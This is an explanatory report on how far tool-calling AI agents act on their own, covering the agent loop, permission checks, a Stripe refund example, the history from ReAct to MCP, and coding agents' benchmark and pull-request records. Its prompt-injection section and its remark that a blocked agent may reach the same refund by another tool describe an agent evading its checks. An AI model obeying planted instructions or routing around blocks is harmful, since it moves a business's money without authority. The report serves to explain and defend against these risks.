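# From Chatbots to Autonomous Coding and Finance Agents: How Far Tool-Calling Autonomy Extends in 2026

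## What a tool-calling agent is and what its autonomy consists of

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on something outside the conversation and then respond to the result. A chatbot, such as the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, takes in text and returns text, and a person has to carry out any suggestions it contains. An agent can send an email, edit a file or issue a payment itself.

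There is no consensus on what defines an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's definition is easier to apply because a developer can list a system's tools, while what counts as "some" independence is a matter of judgment.

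### The loop

A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can request. The model itself only produces output for other software to read; it "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models. With a permission check added, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The software sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
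2. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The software checks whether the agent may make that call.
4. If it may, the software executes the call. It queries the database, writes the file or contacts the payment company.
5. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
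6. The model either makes another call, in which case the process repeats from step 3, or gives a final answer, and the loop ends.

Each response from the model includes a code for why the model stopped. If the code indicates a tool call, the software continues the loop. Any other code ends the loop, whether the model has finished its answer, reached a length limit or refused the request. A plain chatbot exchange is the case where the model makes no tool calls.

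Step 3, the permission check, is optional. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists it among the steps of the basic loop, and developers choose whether to add one. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. It uses "SHOULD" for this recommendation and reserves "MUST" for requirements such as the metadata in each request. With some tools, the developer can't check each call beforehand. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the developer's software can usually detect a search only after it has happened.

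### A refund of 40 dollars

Take an online shop whose agent answers customers' emails. The shop has given the agent two tools: one looks up payments, and the other issues refunds through Stripe, a payment processor. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the 40 dollars back. The model first calls the lookup tool, and the software returns the identifier and amount of the payment. The model then produces a call along these lines:

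```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "create_refund",
  "input": {
    "payment_intent": "pi_example",
    "amount": 4000
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the software match the result to this request, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The `name` selects the tool, and `input` holds the details. The amount is 4000 because Stripe takes refund amounts in cents, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*; an amount of 40 would refund only 40 cents. No money has moved yet because the call is only text, and it can still fail to become a refund in several ways.

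A person can stop the call, because the shop's software can display it and wait for a clerk to approve it. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, refunds also need human confirmation when an agent connects through Stripe's MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents) with an employee's login. The agent passes on a link, and the employee reviews the request in Stripe's dashboard. Once the employee approves it, the agent receives a token, but the employee still has to tell the agent to try again. A request that nobody approves expires after 24 hours. Stripe's list does not mark cancelling a customer's subscription as needing confirmation, although a business can add its own approval rules.

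A spending limit works without anyone watching. Before the request leaves the shop, a few lines of code compare the amount with a cap. A cap of 50 dollars lets this refund through, while a cap of 25 dollars blocks it or sends it to a clerk. The cap belongs in the code because a written instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than 25 dollars", works only as long as the model follows it.

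The remaining barrier is the credential, because Stripe acts on a request only if it comes with a valid key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a business can limit a key by choosing None, Read or Write for each kind of record, with None as the default. An agent that tries to create a refund with a key that can only read refunds gets an error. A full secret key has no such limits, so any person or agent holding it can create charges, issue refunds, trigger payouts and read customer data. Stripe told businesses to stop using full keys with its MCP server by 30 November 2026 and to switch to keys made for agents or to an employee's login.

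Stripe can also require human approval for some actions an agent attempts with its key. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, if an agent uses its key to attempt a refund covered by an approval rule, Stripe returns an error and automatically files a request for review.

When a call is blocked, the software can return the error to the model as the result of the call, and the loop continues. The model may tell the customer that a colleague will look into it, or ask the clerk for access. It may also call a different tool that leads to the same outcome, so the shop has to consider everything the agent can reach, not just the refund tool.

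### Capability, action space and autonomy

The refund agent has three properties that discussions of AI agents often confuse. Its capability is how well it can do the task, including whether it finds the right payment, applies the shop's policy correctly and writes 4000 instead of 40. Its action space is the set of things its tools and credentials let it do. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. The shop can change any one of these without changing the others.

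Suppose the shop replaces the model with a stronger one. The new model misreads fewer complaints and notices when a customer has already had a refund. Its tools and key are unchanged, and the clerk still approves every refund, so only its capability has increased.

Now suppose the shop keeps the old model and the clerk but gives the agent a key that can also send money to outside bank accounts. This expands the action space without making the model any better at its job. The shop could shrink the action space just as easily. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in information that the software already has. In its refund example, the tool `submit_refund()` takes no inputs because the software already knows the order number. The model can then request a refund only for the current order.

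Finally, the shop can keep the same model, tools and key but stop requiring the clerk's approval for refunds under 50 dollars. The agent can now issue the 40-dollar refund without anyone reviewing it, and its autonomy is the only thing that has changed. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code offer this choice through a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking.

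*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for treating autonomy as this kind of choice. Its example is an agent with a fixed model and set of tools that is asked for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The paper describes how the agent would work at five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. In the shop example, an *operator* handles the complaint personally and uses the agent for tasks such as summarizing the refund policy. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent plans and executes. An *approver* is involved only when the stakes are high, and an *observer* watches and can use an emergency stop. These hypothetical descriptions show that a developer can set the level separately from the model, but they don't measure how well an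 agent performs at each level.

An agent with few tools can still be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but has a tiny action space, because it can use only a calculator. An agent with dozens of tools that asks before every step has a large action space but little autonomy.

Companies already separate ability from authority when they manage people. An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this distinction to agents in a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. The scheme rates each agent twice on a five-level scale, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. An agent's permission can be lower than its capability but not higher, so a system that can only give advice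 never gets authority to run a workflow. ExxonMobil's own data-engineering agent rates high on capability, but the company deliberately gives it a lower level of permission.

The field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring an agent's impact and oversight from the code that runs it, without starting the agent. Impact in that sense overlaps with what other researchers call action space. A published figure for "autonomy" may therefore measure any of the three properties. Completing a day-long programming task in a test shows that an agent is capable, but not that anyone lets it work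 unattended for a day.

### Kinds of tools

An agent's action space depends on what its tools do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, sorts some 177,000 published tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Stein points out that an agent with only the first two kinds can still mislead its user but cannot carry out a harmful action itself. The table gives examples, together with actions that a person can and cannot undo.

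| Field | Perception | Reasoning | Action | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Read a project's files | Check the code for likely errors | Edit files, run commands | Commit an edit to a repository, which keeps the old version | Delete files that exist nowhere else |
| Database | Run a query that only reads | Find probable duplicates | Change or delete records | Change a record after saving a backup | Delete a table that has no backup |
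| Payments | Look up a payment | Compare a claim with the refund policy | Issue a refund | Edit a draft invoice | Complete a refund |

Stein also separates narrow tools from general-purpose ones. A narrow tool works in a constrained setting. For example, it may send only one cryptocurrency or read data from only one service. A general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser or runs any code, lets an agent act in a setting with few constraints. Stripe's write tool is between the two, since it works only within Stripe but can create customers, update prices and issue refunds.

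When an agent has general-purpose tools, it is hard to tell from a list of them everything it can do. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the login, or through code if it has an access token. Similarly, if the shop's agent has a browser and a clerk's password, it can issue refunds on Stripe's website even without a refund tool. An accurate account of what an agent can reach therefore has to cover its credentials as well as its tools.

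### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a repository, where a person can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. They add that reversibility depends heavily on the application. For example, if a commit triggers an automatic release to live systems, restoring the old code will not recover data that the new code has deleted.

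The 40-dollar refund is in practice irreversible. According to Stripe's *List all refunds*, a business can cancel a refund only while it still requires action from the customer, which happens with only some payment methods. Otherwise, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

For this reason, IMDA counts reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, and suggests requiring approval at critical steps such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Such a rule need not interrupt an agent often, since only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's usage study appeared irreversible.

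The software must, however, be able to identify which calls to hold back. MCP has four labels that let a tool's provider state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The repetition label matters for refunds, for example. If the connection drops after Stripe has processed a refund and the agent tries again, a tool without protection against repeats could pay the customer twice. When a label is missing, the standard's default is the riskier answer, though programs vary in how strictly they follow it.

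The labels are only hints, and a provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) advise developers to base any guarantees on controls that work even if a label is false. For the shop, those controls are the cap in the code and the limits on the key.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those someone else has put in the material they read.

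A planted instruction can do more harm once an agent holds credentials. A chatbot that follows one produces a bad answer, which its reader may notice and ignore. If the refund agent follows one, it can move the shop's money, and the request reaches Stripe with a valid key, just as a proper refund would. Stein observes that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has tools to act with. The possible loss therefore depends on the agent's action space, and the chance that someone catches the call in time depends on its autonomy. A more capable model may follow fewer planted instructions, but a key that cannot create refunds blocks the payment even when the model follows one.

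## 2022 to 2024: language models learn to call tools

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI built WebGPT, a language model that looked things up with a web browser, but training it took expensive human feedback. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found cheaper ways to teach tool use, and companies made tool calls an ordinary product feature. The models from those years are now obsolete, and current ones score far higher.

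### ReAct: reasoning between actions

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it cannot check its facts by reasoning alone. A model that only acts, on the other hand, has nowhere to plan. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting by treating a thought as one more kind of action. At each step, the agent either acts or writes a thought, which can be any text. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text that the model reads before its next step.

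In question answering, each round consists of a thought ("I need to search for the magazine's founding year"), an action (a Wikipedia search) and an observation (the text the search returns). The prompt contained one to six worked examples, and Google's PaLM-540B continued the pattern without being trained to do so.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and Fever has claims to confirm or refute. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

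| Test | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (best of several prompts) | not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Human experts reached 59.6% on WebShop. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone, so Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. The best result, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that switched from ReAct after seven steps without an answer to a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers.

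*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that ReAct's written thoughts improve planning. Based on experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, it attributes ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. This is a serious objection to the claim about planning, but it matters less for ReAct's format, which later agents adopted.

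### Toolformer: training a model to insert its own calls

ReAct needed worked examples for every kind of task. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, instead trained a model to decide for itself when a tool would help. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it produce its own training data:

1. The model reads ordinary web text and proposes places for tool calls. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it might insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%".
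2. Software executes each call and records the result, here 0.29.
3. A filter keeps only the calls whose results make the following words easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

The filter works with the model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually follow. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the lower of two other losses: with no call at all, and with the call but no result. The filter keeps a call if

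L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. A call therefore survives only if its result is useful, and nobody has to label good and bad calls by hand.

Toolformer could call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4%, against 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. With its tools disabled it scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. It did worse than GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scoring 48.8% against 65.9%. Schick and colleagues attributed this partly to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed search.

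Toolformer also could not use one tool's output as another's input, because the calls in its training data were independent of each other. Although it had learned when to call a tool, it made at most one call per question in the tests, so it could not work through a task over repeated calls.

### Plugins and function calling

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users access to tools through plugins on 23 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a company offering a plugin described its service in a machine-readable file. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and ChatGPT's software gave the model those plugins' descriptions so that it could call the services. Expedia, Instacart and Zapier were among the first partners.

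OpenAI restricted its own plugins. Its browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its Python interpreter had no internet access. Before the launch, testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection.

The plugins lasted about a year. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to the notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit", Gizmodo reported.

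OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request needed a function and to return the function's inputs in a format that software could read. Given "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", for example, the model could return a call to `send_email` with the recipient and text filled in. Developers no longer needed worked examples to get a consistent format from the model. The developer Simon Willison described function calling as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

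The same announcement warned of prompt injection through a tool's output. It advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before the software took consequential actions, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

### AutoGPT: autonomy without the capability

AutoGPT offered much more autonomy. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a game and software company, created the program, which was released on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* The user set a goal, and AutoGPT had GPT-4 split it into subtasks, choose a command, read the result and choose the next one. Its commands included searching the web, handling files and executing code. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reports that it had 44,000 stars on GitHub within seven days.

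By default, AutoGPT stopped before each command. The user could type `y` to approve it, or `y -N` to approve the next N commands. This early permission mode made it very easy to give the agent more autonomy.

Users reported that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, sometimes all night. Xiao blamed its small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking problems into parts. It was also expensive. Xiao estimated that it cost 29 cents per step, or 14.40 dollars for a small task of 50 steps, assuming that every step filled the model's 8,000-token limit for input and output. A user with a similar task the next day had to pay for all the steps again. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) found that such agents did significantly better on WebShop and ALFWorld when they also received suggestions from a model trained on such tasks.

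*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) measures this weakness with 466 everyday research questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that AutoGPT's loop raised GPT-4's score only from 4% without tools to 5%. GPT-4 did better with plugins partly because a person had picked suitable ones for each question. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on GAIA's public questions.

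In April 2023 Joshua Browder, chief executive of the consumer-rights company DoNotPay, announced that he had given AutoGPT access to his bank, financial statements, credit report and email. He reported that it had negotiated a discount from the internet provider Comcast. New Atlas' *The insane promise* suggested that DoNotPay's own app had probably done most of the work.

### SWE-bench, Devin and SWE-agent

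Programming offered a better test of agents because software can check the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

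For each task, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grading software applies the patch and runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and must now pass, while others check that existing features still work. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33 of them.

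Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved only 1.96% of the issues. It worked without tools, writing a patch in one attempt from files that a search program had picked as relevant. When the researchers gave it the files the human developer had edited, it solved 4.8%, so finding the right files was only part of the problem. Jimenez and colleagues add that a patch can pass the tests and still be less readable or efficient than a human one.

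In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser, and it worked through a task by itself while the user watched. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a random sample of 570 SWE-bench issues without help.

Two months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar score for an agent whose code anyone could download. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.47% of the full benchmark, compared with 1.31% for the same model without tools.

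They also tested how much of the improvement came from the tools, using a subset of 300 issues. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of these in one attempt without tools, 11% with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18% with commands the researchers had designed for a language model. Because the model was the same each time, a large part of the agent's capability came from the software around the model.

SWE-agent's file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. When it showed whole files instead, the score on the subset fell from 18% to 12.7%. Its editor ran a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket, and rejected any edit that broke the code. Without the linter, the score was 15%. The score fell to 12% with a search tool that showed results one by one, like those in code editors made for people, because the agent tended to go through every result until it ran out of budget.

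### Do errors compound?

AutoGPT's failures seemed to support a general argument that long tasks were out of reach. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, one wrong step ruins the task, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. Its chance of success drops to one half at 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this argument in 2023 about the individual words a model generates.

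Early results on GAIA roughly fit the formula. GPT-4 with plugins correctly answered 30.3% of the questions that take up to about five steps. Doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, which gives 9.2%. The actual score on questions of five to ten steps was 9.7%. The match is only suggestive because the longer questions also needed more tools.

The weak point is the assumption that one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that sees an error message can try again. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes

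P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step and no repairs, success over 100 steps is again 37%. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors, success rises to 90%, the same as with an error rate of 0.1%.

SWE-agent could recover from failed edits, but one failure made another more likely. About half of its runs with GPT-4 Turbo included at least one failed edit. Any attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, and that chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure. Yang and colleagues attribute 23.4% of the unsolved issues in their subset to a series of failed edits.

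The linter could report only errors of form, and a further 52% of the unsolved issues had patches that did not fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly. An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it and the action can be undone. The simple formula is therefore too pessimistic for programming, where tests expose many errors and a repository keeps old versions. It applies better to actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment to the wrong person. From 2025, researchers directly measured the length of the tasks agents could finish.

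### Computer use

In May 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that models lacked the visual ability to operate graphical programs directly. That October, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Computer use runs on the ordinary tool loop. The calls are mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing text, and the results are screenshots.

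The first version was slow and made many mistakes. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks when it worked from screenshots alone, and 22% when it could take more steps. The next-best system completed 7.8%, and people usually complete 70 to 75%. It had difficulty scrolling and dragging, and during one Anthropic demonstration it accidentally stopped the screen recording. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks.

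As a general-purpose tool, computer use nevertheless gave an agent a very large action space, which included programs whose makers never planned for agents.

### The Model Context Protocol

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues instead for adapting the software to the agent. It treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional stage, needed only because most software was designed for people.

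In 2024 the obstacle was the number of connections developers had to build. Function calling let a model request a tool, but each application still needed separate code to connect it to each tool. Connecting *N* applications to *M* tools this way takes *N* × *M* connectors. If they all follow one standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of *N* + *M*. With 10 applications and 100 tools, that is 110 connectors instead of 1,000.

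OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge. On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An application that supports MCP gets a list of tools from each server, passes the list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the right server. Anthropic published the specification as open source, added support to its Claude desktop app and supplied ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

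MCP saves work only if other companies adopt it, because a standard that only one company's applications follow is just another connector to write. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, as Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* recounts, and the number of published tools then grew quickly. Each business still has to handle credentials and approvals itself, and simpler connections make it easier to give an agent a large set of possible actions.

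### SWE-bench scores at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, developers usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had selected that August. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. The same agent scores differently on the original set and on Verified, so the table shows which one each system was tested on.

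| Date | System | Issues | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, one attempt without tools | Full set of 2,294 | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Devin | Sample of 570 from the full set | 13.86% |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Full set of 2,294 | 12.47% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Verified set of 500 | 49.0% |
| November 2024 | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full set of 2,294 | about 29% |
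| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, not yet released | Verified set of 500 | 71.7% |

On the full set, which gives the fairest comparison, the best score rose from about 2% to about 29% in just over a year. OpenHands, the open-source agent that achieved the later score, had both a stronger model and the tools that Claude 2 had lacked, so the increase reflects both changes. All of these agents worked on isolated copies of the projects, where a wrong patch did no damage.

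## 2025 and 2026: coding agents take on whole repositories

In 2025 coding agents moved from test copies of repositories to repositories that companies and volunteers were using. These agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A developer gives an agent a task and gets back a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review and that takes effect only after someone merges it.

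### One change from issue to merge

Suppose the online shop starts selling lamps in Japan, and its order page shows a price of 5,000 yen as 50 yen. The code divides every amount by 100 to turn cents into dollars, but the yen has no cents. The fix takes only a few lines once someone has found the right place. With Copilot, the change goes through these steps:

1. An employee describes the wrong price in an issue and assigns the issue to Copilot, as she would to a colleague.
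2. The agent searches the repository for the code that formats prices. If the employee started the task on GitHub's website, she can ask for a plan and correct it before the agent changes anything.
3. The agent edits the files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code alone. It does this in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers.
4. The agent runs the project's tests there. If its change has broken the dollar prices, it can read the error and try again.
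5. The agent commits the change, opens a draft pull request and asks the employee for a review.
6. The employee reads the change. If she also wants a test for yen prices, she mentions `@copilot` in a comment, and the agent goes back to work.
7. A second person approves the pull request, and someone merges it.

The agent usually does the second to fifth steps alone, while people choose the task, judge the result and decide whether to merge it. The first step does not always need a person either. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a business can have Copilot start on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, in which case people are involved only at the review.

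GitHub has built two checks into the later steps. The first applies to the many repositories that require a colleague to approve each pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in these repositories, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count. Without this rule, an employee could assign the agent a change and then approve it herself without anyone else seeing it.

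The second check applies to workflows, the scripts that GitHub runs when code changes. Some workflows have access to passwords and keys, and a pull request can alter the workflow files themselves. So by default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the pull request and clicked a button. A repository's administrators can turn this check off. Copilot's pull requests always start as drafts, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*.

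Copilot also has fixed limits on the size of a task. A session stops after 59 minutes, and the agent can change only one repository and open only one pull request per task. If the shop's accounting code had the same error but was in a separate repository, the shop would need to give Copilot a second task to fix it.

Other agents work on the developer's own computer, where they can edit files directly and the permission mode determines when they have to ask. They can also take on problems less neatly described than the yen price. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about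 two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Agents often leave traces on GitHub, so researchers can find their pull requests and see what happened to them. Many studies use a dataset called AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. *VeeReview* (2026) uses a later version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

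AIDev identifies agents' pull requests by account name, platform labels or commit metadata (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), so it misses code that a developer wrote with an agent but submitted without any of these marks. Most of the studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so averages over the set mostly reflect Codex.

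The data are also old by the field's standards. Among the coding agents, Devin's records begin in December 2024 and Cursor's run from May to August 2025, so studies published in 2026 may describe models that developers have since replaced. AIDev also cannot show how autonomous the agents were because, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out, it does not separate pull requests that an agent submitted by itself from those that a person requested.

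In repositories with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). No person commented on 1,249 of these pull requests, although someone may have read them before closing or merging them.

The acceptance rate depends on the kind of change. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds higher acceptance for documentation and maintenance than for new features and bug fixes. Codex's documentation changes had the highest rate, at 92%. VeeReview cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which maintainers rejected 46% of the bug fixes that agents proposed.

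Comparisons between agents are less reliable. The same task-level study gives average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot, but *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives Copilot 68%, based on a filtered set of 2,194 pull requests. It also warns that the records cover 32 weeks of Devin's work but only 11 of Copilot's, and that differences between agents may reflect where people used them rather than how good they were.

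### Agents compared with people

Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, even within the same popular repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), in its overview of the research, reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code's pull requests with ones the same developers had written themselves for the same projects, and that maintainers still merged Claude Code's less often. This suggests that the gap is not only due to agent users being less experienced or less trusted.

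*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows where the two groups part ways. It looks at changes meant to make software faster, in repositories where the same maintainers reviewed both agents and people. The figures separate approval by a third party from the merge itself:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a third party approved | 35% | 53% |
| Approved pull requests that someone merged | 95% | 96% |
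| Unapproved pull requests that someone merged anyway | 12% | 61% |

Once a reviewer has approved a change, it makes almost no difference whether a person or an agent wrote it. Much of the gap between the two appears before approval. In one project, crewAI, reviewers approved 205 of 284 pull requests from people but only 31 of 283 from agents.

The last row has a different cause. When people's changes were merged without approval, the author did the merging 88% of the time. A trusted developer can often merge their own work, while an agent usually has to wait for somebody else. Part of the difference in merge rates therefore reflects agents' permissions rather than the quality of their code. Trust can also grow with experience. For agents that submit under their own account, such as Copilot and Devin, acceptance rises with the agent's record in that repository.

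The reasons for rejection are similarly mixed. In a sample that Ehsani and colleagues labelled by hand, most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates of other work, and failing builds or tests. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged. Another study found that faults in how the code worked were the main problem, but it covered only rejected pull requests with review comments, so it left out any that reviewers never opened.

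A merge rate does not account for bugs that someone finds months after a change is merged. Sound code can also lower the rate if a maintainer rejects it because a colleague has already fixed the problem.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests, but a maintainer also has to work with the code afterwards. To compare the two standards, the research organisation METR (2026) paid four maintainers to review patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the 296 AI patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

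Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 patches by people that the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

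Some rejected patches did not solve the problem in the issue, even though they passed the tests. Others solved it but broke something else. Still others worked but were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to badly written code. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards.

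METR made some conditions easier for the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests. Other conditions were harder. Each model had a single attempt, whereas developers and agents in the Copilot workflow normally revise a change after comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems and does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

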